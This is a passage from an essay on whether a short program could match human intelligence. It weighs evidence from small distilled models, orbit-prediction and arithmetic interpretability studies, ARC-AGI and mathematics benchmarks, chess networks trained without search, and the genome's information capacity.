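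Better evidence comes from small models trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker, which has 1.5 billion weights. On several mathematics competitions it scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's R1, which came out earlier that year and has 671 billion. On a test of graduate-level science questions, which depend more on knowledge, it scored over 20 percentage points lower than R1. Karpathy's idea predicts this pattern. The evidence is limited, because competition mathematics is a narrow field with plenty of practice material, and a model trained intensively for it may be a specialist.

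Small models in general are catching up quickly with larger ones. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) defines a model's density as the number of weights that a reference series of models would need to match its test scores, divided by its actual number of weights. The paper reports that the highest density among open models had doubled about every three months, so the number of weights needed for the same scores had halved at that rate.

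This is good evidence that the models of any given year are much larger than they need to be to get their test scores. It is weaker evidence about ability in general, since developers can train small models on material that resembles the tests. The trend also can't continue indefinitely. If the number of weights needed for a given score kept halving every 3.3 months, a model with one weight would match the scores of an 8-billion-weight model after nine years. The real minimum is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

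Many small models also get their abilities from large ones. When DeepSeek released R1, it used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written by R1, to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. The small model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on competition mathematics. So a compact program for these problems existed, and finding it took little compute with R1's solutions as data. DeepSeek also reported that training a 32-billion-weight model on R1's solutions worked much better than training it by trial and error, the method that had produced R1. The easiest known way to find a small program that reasons well may be to train a much larger one first.

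## Whether trained models handle problems unlike their training data

A program can predict its data accurately without containing the rule that produced them. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could then predict where planets would be, but not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples. If trained models have learned only patterns like Kepler's ellipses, and not the laws behind them, their accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence that they can do everything people can.

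### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with simulated planets. They generated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems that weren't in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet stays where it is.

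Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the transformer a little further, on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

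They repeated the test with 10,000 more solar systems and used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. The program produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each of five samples of the transformer's predictions. In one of these laws, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The researchers then gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. The formula program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information for a learner that represented the right quantities.

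An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that a network trained only to predict moves may keep only the information about the board that it needs for that task. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until nearly every move they predicted was legal. The researchers then trained one of these networks to reproduce the board. It often put discs in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one.

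Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet along with ten of the true forces, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, although any of these models could have stated Newton's law. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

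Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the transformer's failure to the format of its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, the transformer had only a rough map of space, on which a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud, so it couldn't reliably calculate distances, let alone forces.

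Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the transformer had 100 past positions, it learned something like Kepler's method. The researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal values, but the force less precisely. When it had only the two latest positions, they could read the force almost perfectly, but the ellipse less precisely.

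Two positions are enough for Newton's method. They show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and the force determines its acceleration, so

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent force. But Liu and colleagues already knew from Newton's law that two positions would be enough. They also made the sun's pull equally strong in every system, so the transformer didn't have to work out any masses. And reading force from a network's internal values is a weaker test than making the network use force in a new task.

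The transformer given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's method.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Column addition is another short rule that covers far more cases than anyone could list. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule inside four language models. They replaced some of a model's internal values with those it produced for a different sum and recorded which replacements changed the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (1.5 per cent of the layer) were enough to get most answers right. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable pattern, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is between 150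 and 180".

Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. Together, such partial rules can produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only the correct answer, 158, fits all three.

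When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell from 95 per cent to about 66 per cent on average for sums that fit the pattern, and fell less for other sums. The neurons therefore contribute to the answers, but no single pattern is essential. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

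These heuristics take up much more space than the rule they replace, and they work less well. The researchers studied 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations, on numbers up to 1,000, whereas a few lines of code can add numbers of any length.

The heuristics do generalize somewhat. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports that in several Llama 3 models, the same neurons mostly follow the same patterns whether an arithmetic problem is written in symbols, words or code, though less consistently for division.

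*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports more order in how three models of similar size add numbers up to 99. The models represent each number as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They add by moving the position around each circle, like the hand of a clock. For 27 + 35, the position on the circle of ten moves five steps from 7 to 2, the last digit of the answer, and the position on the circle of a hundred moves from 27 to 62.

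To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's internal values with values calculated from the line and circles alone. The replacements had most of the effect of the originals. This result may partly fit the bag of heuristics, because a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could belong to a circle of ten. But the line and circles explained less about some other tasks, including division. The models also got some sums wrong, with Llama 3.1 8B answering 98.0 per cent correctly and GPT-J 80.5 per cent.

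Small networks trained only on addition can learn a cleaner version of the method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that adds on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 wraps around to 13. A single circle gives the right answer the highest score, but its neighbours score nearly as high. Circles that turn several times as fast produce sharper peaks in the scores, but more of them. The peaks from all the circles coincide only at the right answer, so it stands out when the network adds up the scores. Gradient descent can therefore find a compact procedure that covers all 12,769 possible sums, at least in a small network with nothing else to learn.

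Large models may use systematic procedures and shortcuts at the same time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that a language model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms, some much more reliable than others. The model can reach a correct answer through shortcuts that would fail on the next problem, or give a wrong answer because other mechanisms outweighed a sound procedure. When a person explains something well, we can usually infer that they can also apply it. Queloz and Beckmann think this inference is much riskier with a language model.

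### Working one step at a time

A model can also write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this in successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, as it solved sums of two, four and six digits. Dalton could read the carries from the model's internal values, but changing those values to reverse a carry rarely changed the answer in the right way. One method worked in at most 12.5 per cent of cases, and another never worked. The model may not use the carries as a person would, or the methods may not be good enough to control them.

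The written steps had a clearer effect. The final version of Olmo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. When Dalton gave the final version's written steps to earlier versions, they became more accurate too. The useful change was therefore in the steps the final version wrote, which the earlier versions could already use.

The instructions a model receives can also change how it adds. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) presents a formula for how accuracy should fall as numbers get longer, provided the model uses the same method at every length. The formula fitted a DeepSeek model and Gemini Flash but failed completely for Gemini Pro until the prompt required a particular digit-by-digit method. Before that, Gemini Pro may have been using different methods for different lengths.

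A model that adds single digits by heuristics can still add long numbers by a general method, as long as it writes down the carries and gets each step right. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, a 20-step sum comes out right 98 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step calculation only 37 per cent of the time. Heuristics inside a model therefore don't rule out general ability in the whole system, though they may make it unreliable on long tasks.

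### Tests designed to be new

Adding longer numbers is only a small departure from the training data. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure larger departures. It treats an algebraic expression as a circuit whose size is the number of connections and whose depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. A model might train on a + b and a × b, which each have size 2 and depth 1, and then be tested on (a + b) × (c + d), which has size 6 and depth 2. The test is fair because the model has already seen both operations, and it measures whether the model can combine them in new ways.

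Researchers can test a model on combinations absent from its training data when they control that data, but nobody knows every combination in a large language model's training text. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which commercial models could guess answer options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the models had seen the questions in training. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect whether test questions had leaked into training data.

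Chollet's ARC puzzles reduce this problem because each one has its own rule, and the organisers keep the puzzles used for official scores out of general circulation. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, still uses coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. Each game has been solved by at least one human tester.

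| Test | Date | Model | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 |

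The 95.0 per cent comes from OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published the last two scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both scores are for the same model with different harnesses, so the difference between them isn't progress over time.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It describes the screen to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game. Because a language model's input has a maximum length, the harness also controls which earlier moves to keep, shorten or drop in a long game. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that OpenAI designed for managing the record of earlier moves. The score of 99.9 per cent therefore belongs to a larger program,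 made up of GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's software for managing its context.

That software probably adds very little to the program's length. Even a megabyte of it would be 1/4,000 the size of the rounded weights of Llama 3 8B, a much older and smaller model. Yet changing the harness raised the score by 37 percentage points. When estimating how long a human-level program must be, it makes sense to count the harness, since people also use memory when they play. Counting it would be a problem only if the software contained hints about these particular games, because the developers would then have done part of the work.

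These systems are hard to describe as little more than elaborate lookup tables, which was Chollet's view of deep learning in 2019. A table of moves from old games wouldn't tell a player how to win a new game. But Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on how much experience a learner needs. GPT-6 Astra learned from far more text than anyone could read, so a high score doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as a person.

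A model can also do well on one kind of new problem and badly on another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the original ARC-AGI puzzles but 0.37 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games when they came out. The harness may partly explain the gap. Developers had six months to improve their models at this kind of game before GPT-6 Astra's result, so Astra's score may overstate how well it would do on the next unfamiliar format. A fairer test would use a format that no developer had seen and measure the first attempt.

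### Mathematics and checkable proofs

Mathematics offers problems that are both new and easy to mark. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems with definite answers. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

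Because of the corrections, the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent on all the problems would have been only about 9 per cent on the answerable ones.

A proof is better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer alone. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a proof passes, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is new and interesting. The other manuscripts lack this check, and OpenAI acknowledges that they could contain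 errors. Outside mathematicians have had little time to examine any of the manuscripts.

These results count against Kosoy's claim that proving theorems is a creative task at which narrow AI fails. If the Lean proofs hold up and some of them needed new ideas, the claim is false of systems that learn by gradient descent. If she replied that such a system is no longer narrow, she would have to accept that gradient descent had found the kind of system she expected no feasible search to find, or at least one much closer to it. Her critic's view, that theorem proving is fairly narrow once someone has fixed the axioms, fits the results better. If that view is right, success in mathematics is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

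Dean and Naibo argued that AI methods had settled only mathematical statements of low logical complexity, roughly those that one can confirm by finding a single finite object. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that one of the new results concerns a region where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers, is never zero. Such regions contain infinitely many points, so nobody could prove such a result by checking points one at a time. If the proof is correct, Dean and Naibo's description doesn't cover this result. Their more general point, that no program can settle every mathematical question, is a theorem, but it doesn't distinguish machines from people, who can't settle every question either.

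### Research without an answer key

AI systems have done less well when success depends on judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned the answers from them. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

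Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer work that resembles their own. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than either model. Still, novelty alone can't easily explain the contrast with mathematics, since the FrontierMath problems were difficult and unfamiliar too. A more likely explanation is that a computer can check a mathematical answer or a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for correct work over a very large number of attempts. No program can reliably check whether an experiment answers the question that motivated it. If this is right, models should improve fastest at new problems whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably, and more slowly at those that need an expert's opinion.

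These tests also don't refute the claim that narrow systems can't formulate new physical theories. Vafa's transformer didn't find the law of gravity, and Liu's transformer represented force well only after researchers restricted it to two positions.

A program could match most people without discovering a law of nature. Kepler published his first two laws of planetary motion in 1609, and Newton published the first full explanation of them in 1687. A more relevant test of human-level ability would be something ordinary people do regularly, such as learning an unfamiliar job over several months while the work changes. Grid puzzles, short games and mathematical problems don't test this.

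## Whether training avoids the search or relies on search done earlier

The largest training runs use fewer than 2^90 operations, but that count leaves out any work that went into the training data. If people, evolution or other programs had already done the searching, a low operation count might show only that an answer is easier to copy than to find. We can measure how much this matters in chess, because one program can supply all the answers that another learns from.

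### Grandmaster chess without search

Most chess programs choose a move by searching. They try out sequences of moves and replies, and estimate who is winning in the positions they reach. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn to play well without searching.

The training data came from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. These games contained about 530 million positions. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time, searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. Scoring all 15.3 billion moves took 8,864 days of computing time, or about 24 years.

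Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores. During a game, the network scores each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-scoring one. In fast games on Lichess it earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

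Against other programs the network's rating was only 2299, while Stockfish with 50 milliseconds a move reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest possible reasons why the network rated lower against programs than against people: people resign lost games that a program would play on, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also had trouble finishing won games, because it would rate several moves as almost certain to win and switch between plans. When its top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them, so the player that earned these ratings did use some search.

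The network learned something general from Stockfish's searches, since it applies what it learned to new positions. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone can build a strong chess program without using search at some stage. Ruoss and colleagues say that their method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source. Stockfish itself used a small network trained on the estimates of an earlier version that relied on human chess knowledge.

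Stockfish's scores save time more than they supply information. Each score is one of 128 possible grades, so it takes 7 bits, and all the scores together take 107 billion bits. But anyone with the games and Stockfish could compute the scores again, so they add little more than Stockfish's length to the complexity of the trained network. At a billion operations a second, 8,864 days of searching is about 2^59 operations, which adds only 59 bits to Levin complexity.

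### Search during training

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, so it had to do its own searching. Its network estimates who is winning and how promising each move is. During training, AlphaZero used these estimates to decide which lines of play to try out, and the search usually found better moves than the network's estimates alone. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to better predict the moves found by the search and the results of the games. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle continued for 44 million games in the version that Ruoss and colleagues tested.

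In a tournament, they compared their network with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The table gives the ratings with and without search during play.

| Player | Source of training | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | Stockfish's scores | None | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, value network | Self-play | None | 1992 |
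| AlphaZero | Self-play | 400 simulations a move | 2470 |
| Leela, value network | Self-play | None | 2418 |
| Leela | Self-play | 400 simulations a move | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 | Not applicable | 50 milliseconds a move | 2711 |

These comparisons are rough because the players differ in their inputs and training. But Leela's network without search beat the transformer that had learned from Stockfish, which shows that self-play can also build the results of search into a network's weights. A later Leela network reaches grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Search during play still adds 440 points to Leela's rating, so Leela with search should score about 93 per cent against Leela without it.

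AlphaZero needed no earlier search for good moves. But chess has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games quickly and always tell who won. Computers can also check proofs, but rewarding a language model for correct proofs works only if some of its attempts succeed.

Suppose a proof is 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so choosing each token takes about 17 bits. An untrained network that picked tokens evenly would write the proof about once in 2^1,700 attempts. A model that had learned from text to give each correct token a probability of 93 per cent would write it about once in 1,400. Other proofs would count too, but there would have to be astronomically many of them for the untrained network to have a realistic chance. In this example, learning from text covers about 1,690 of the 1,700 bits and leaves about 10 for the search during training.

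### Human text as a record of search

Text can record the result of a long search in little space. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Someone testing odd divisors one at a time would need nearly 97 million divisions to reach the smaller factor, but checking the answer takes a single multiplication. A model trained on text that includes Cole's equation can reproduce it without doing any of that work. Kepler spent years on the orbit of Mars before he settled on an ellipse, and his conclusion fits in one sentence of a textbook.

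Books also contain methods, which are more useful to a learner than isolated answers. A technique that took mathematicians centuries to develop may help with a problem nobody had thought of. If OpenAI's recent proofs hold up, the model can't have copied them from its training text, but it could have learned the mathematics they build on from that text.

However, text gives a learner less guidance than Stockfish's scores do. Stockfish scored every legal move, including the bad ones, while people mostly publish what worked. Ruoss and colleagues trained one small network to predict the score of every legal move and another to predict only Stockfish's best move. The first solved 83.3 per cent of a set of puzzles, and the second solved 65.7 per cent. Further tests suggested that the difference came largely from the number of examples, since each position provides only one best move but about 30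 scored moves.

Language models have trained on records of many chess games, usually without scores for the moves that the players rejected. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was rated 1755 against other programs, more than 500 points below the transformer that had learned from Stockfish. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no language model had yet reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. DeepSeek's small models had better training material for mathematics, because they learned from worked solutions that the larger R1 had written for them.

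Nobody knows how much search went into human text, but we can make a generous estimate. Suppose that 100 billion people have each thought for a billion seconds, and that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. The total is 10^35 operations, about 200 million times the number used to train Grok 4. Estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude, and most thoughts never contributed to a written sentence.

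Even that much thinking would add only 116 bits to a program's Levin complexity, compared with 89 for the training run. If a human-level program has a Levin complexity of billions of bits, the time people spent thinking can't be the reason. Most of those bits would have to come from observations of the world, accidents of history and culture, or what evolution had already put into human brains.

This helps to explain how Kosoy could be partly right about search and still wrong about what engineers could do. She expected that they would need to reverse-engineer the brain, but they instead trained models on what people produce. The success of those models is strong evidence that copying human output can work without reverse-engineering the brain, but much weaker evidence about whether a search could have succeeded with no human examples.

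### What the genome can hold

Children learn to talk without reading trillions of words, but they too may rely on an earlier search, because natural selection shaped their brains. The genome limits how much of that search's results they could have inherited. Each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes, less than a fifth of the size of Llama 3 8B's rounded weights. *Lost in translation* compares this to an old compact disc and considers it implausible that every base pair matters to the brain.

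The genome is far too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) assumes 10^11 nerve cells with 1,000 connections each. Identifying the cell at the far end of a connection takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so the list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, more than 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections.

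In the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen tries to estimate how much of the genome accounts for human intelligence. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, which hold 250 million bits. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of these concern the brain, leaving 125 million bits, or about as much information as 25 million English words. He allows ten numbers for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or about 70 quadrillion bits in all. The genetic description is then about half a billion times shorter than the description of the wiring.

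Nielsen warns that these figures are very rough. Nobody knows what share of the genetic difference affects the brain, and much of it may be minor fine-tuning. He also doesn't count the bits needed to specify where each difference is in the genome. Most importantly, 125 million bits would describe only how to turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one. A program that starts from nothing would also need whatever the two species share. Nielsen admits that this shared part may be the key to intelligence, though he guesses that it isn't.

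In a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from the small size of the genome that the brain's design is fairly simple. A critic who had studied neuroscience objected that the brain also gets information from its environment, so a small genome doesn't imply a simple brain. The critic added that a small design needn't contain deep insights into intelligence. By analogy, the critic said, programmers who had to fit Windows into a smaller file might just find ways to reuse its code that wouldn't help them build a better operating system. A reader replied that a real project was trying to do the work of Windows and Office in about 20,000 lines, and that reusing code had made the result more flexible.

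Other readers pointed out that a newborn has had little input from the world but can already learn. They argued that the genome still limits how long a program needs to be if it is to learn to think as people do from experiences like a child's. This reply is right about the learner, but it doesn't settle the size of an adult's mind. Disputes about how much DNA is junk don't affect the argument, because 750 megabytes is the limit even if every base pair matters.

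The genome's length doesn't count everything needed to build a person, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it and a womb for the embryo to grow in, just as microgpt needs Python. The genome contains instructions for most of the cell's machinery, so the extra length may be modest, but nobody has measured it.

*A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) argues that genes and experience together can't account for the brain's structure, and that self-organisation accounts for the rest. Self-organisation can produce a lot of wiring from a few rules. But if the process is predictable, the result has almost no more Kolmogorov complexity than the rules and the starting conditions. If it depends on chance, the extra complexity is noise, which needn't make the brain more capable.

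### Evolution as a learning process

Zador thinks evolution did much of the learning we credit to young animals. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. By contrast, engineers used more than 10 million labelled examples to train one system to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to collect as many answers.

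Zador describes two loops of learning. In the outer loop, natural selection changes the genome over many generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. In the inner loop, an animal learns from its own experience with the brain that the genome helped to build. Training a network from random weights has to do the work of both loops, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

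On this view, a language model inherits less than a baby does and has to make up for it with much more data. But Zador's best examples are innate behaviours in other animals, and he accepts that people spend an unusually long time learning. Defenders of a universal learning machine can reply that we can't infer much about how a person learns algebra from how a spider hunts. Zador also wrote that networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's language and that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Language models are a counterexample to the first claim and evidence against the second, but his account of what animals inherit doesn't depend on either.

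### The genomic bottleneck experiment

Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may favour wiring rules that work in many situations. Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested this idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). A large network performs a task, and a much smaller one represents the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them, so it can fill in hundreds of thousands of weights one at a time.

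Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to imitate the large one's weights, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well the generated network worked before any further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct at the start (per cent) | Correct after ordinary training (per cent) |
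|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94 | 98 |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79 | 98 |
| Small colour photographs | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76 | 89 |

Random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time on these tasks. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, the network did no better than chance, so its ability depended on how the small network had arranged the weights. On the video game BeamRider, the generated network played almost perfectly from the start, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

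The results were less impressive for a simulated running animal, where the main tests used only 4.9-fold compression. But the animal ran normally when controlled by the generated network, whereas it often tumbled or slid on its back when controlled by networks trained in the usual way. The generated network also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent.

Compression gave the photograph network a better start but didn't make it learn faster. A compressed digit recogniser learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than an untrained network, though a compressed photograph recogniser was a good starting point for reading house numbers. The search also differed from natural evolution, because Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent throughout and fed what the large network had learned back into the artificial genome.

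Later work also finds that networks can be described far more compactly than by listing their weights. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that generated wiring was more compressible and withstood disturbance better than directly trained wiring on two tasks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that specifies only the probability of a connection between two types of cell and works better at high compression. If Zador's estimate is right, the human brain would still need far more compression than the 3,500-fold achieved on BeamRider.

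The short descriptions in this experiment took more training to find than the long ones. For the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated the cycle 500 times, each time training the large network on a sixth of the examples. That comes to about 83 passes through the data, compared with about 20 for ordinary training, and they also had to train the small network.

### Baum's compact program

Baum (2004) made a similar argument about the mind well before these experiments. In *What is Thought?*, he holds that the mind runs a compact program, that the compact version is in the DNA, and that evolution did most of the computation needed to find it. A short program that copes with a vast number of situations can't have a separate answer for each. It has to exploit structure they share, as Newton's law does, so it should cope with new situations too.

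Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's rough estimate of how efficient evolution's search would have had to be. Baum puts the program in the DNA at about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. If a method could find the best n-bit program in n^4 trials, it would need about 4 × 10^31 trials for 80 million bits, fewer than the roughly 10^35 creatures he thinks evolution tried on the way to humans.

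Baum suggests that evolution, besides building on small improvements, may have improved its own way of searching. One gene effectively means "build an eye here", so a mutation could produce a whole eye in a new place without the eye having to evolve again. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum 2008) gives the example of a limb, in which muscles attach themselves to the bones, and nerves and blood vessels grow towards the places that need them. A mutation that changes a bone can therefore succeed without matching mutations for the muscles, nerves and blood vessels.

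If evolution searched this efficiently, finding the mind's program need not have taken extraordinary luck. But the n^4 method is hypothetical, and Palermo questions how closely evolution resembles a search for one best program. Ants and humans are both successful, for example, and there is no obvious way to say which is fitter.

Baum expected engineers to find it very hard to produce a human-level program. He called it hopeless to write the program by hand or to simulate evolution, which by a later estimate had run through 10^44 creatures. He thought that finding a compact program was NP-hard and that people couldn't see how their own mental modules worked. Training a network on text uses neither method he rejected. Gradient descent computes which way to change every weight, while natural selection depends only on how well a whole creature did. The text also contains skills that a simulated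 evolution would have to discover.

Baum's theory explains why text might be so valuable. He argues that people use speech to pass on useful mental programs, which later generations build on, and that these programs account for most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence. If he is right, much of what separates people from chimpanzees is in human culture, which a language model can learn from text, and Nielsen's 125 million bits matter less than he guessed.

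### Short programs can be expensive to find

A short program, like a short cipher key, can be very hard to find. Zador's rule "find the network that plays Go as well as possible" fits on one line, but following it could require an immense amount of computation.

Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a program that simulates 10^44 competing organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's length. Levin complexity would add about 146 bits for the number of organisms, plus the logarithm of the time needed to simulate each one. If someone made a million random changes during the simulation, the program would have to include those too. Real evolution had both chance mutations and a complicated environment, so we can't infer that its products have low Kolmogorov complexity.

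The physicist Steve Hsu, in *Eric Baum* (2009), points out that people who compare brains with computers usually ask what it would take to simulate a brain, but forget to ask what it would take to evolve one. We can also ask what it took to discover the learners that people designed. Microgpt is only 200 lines long, but researchers tried a great many other designs between publishing the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 and the transformer in 2017. Microgpt's length is good evidence about how long a learner needs to be, but not about how hard it was to discover.

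A trained model can also be long and still fairly easy to find if the text it learns from already exists. Engineers building a human-level program can use that text, along with decades of research, without repeating the searches that produced them. Someone who wants to know how hard intelligence is to find from scratch has to count those searches too. AlphaZero showed this for chess by starting from the rules. A comparable test for general intelligence would be whether a system could learn to reason and solve new problems as well as people do without human text or other human examples, perhaps in a simulated world.
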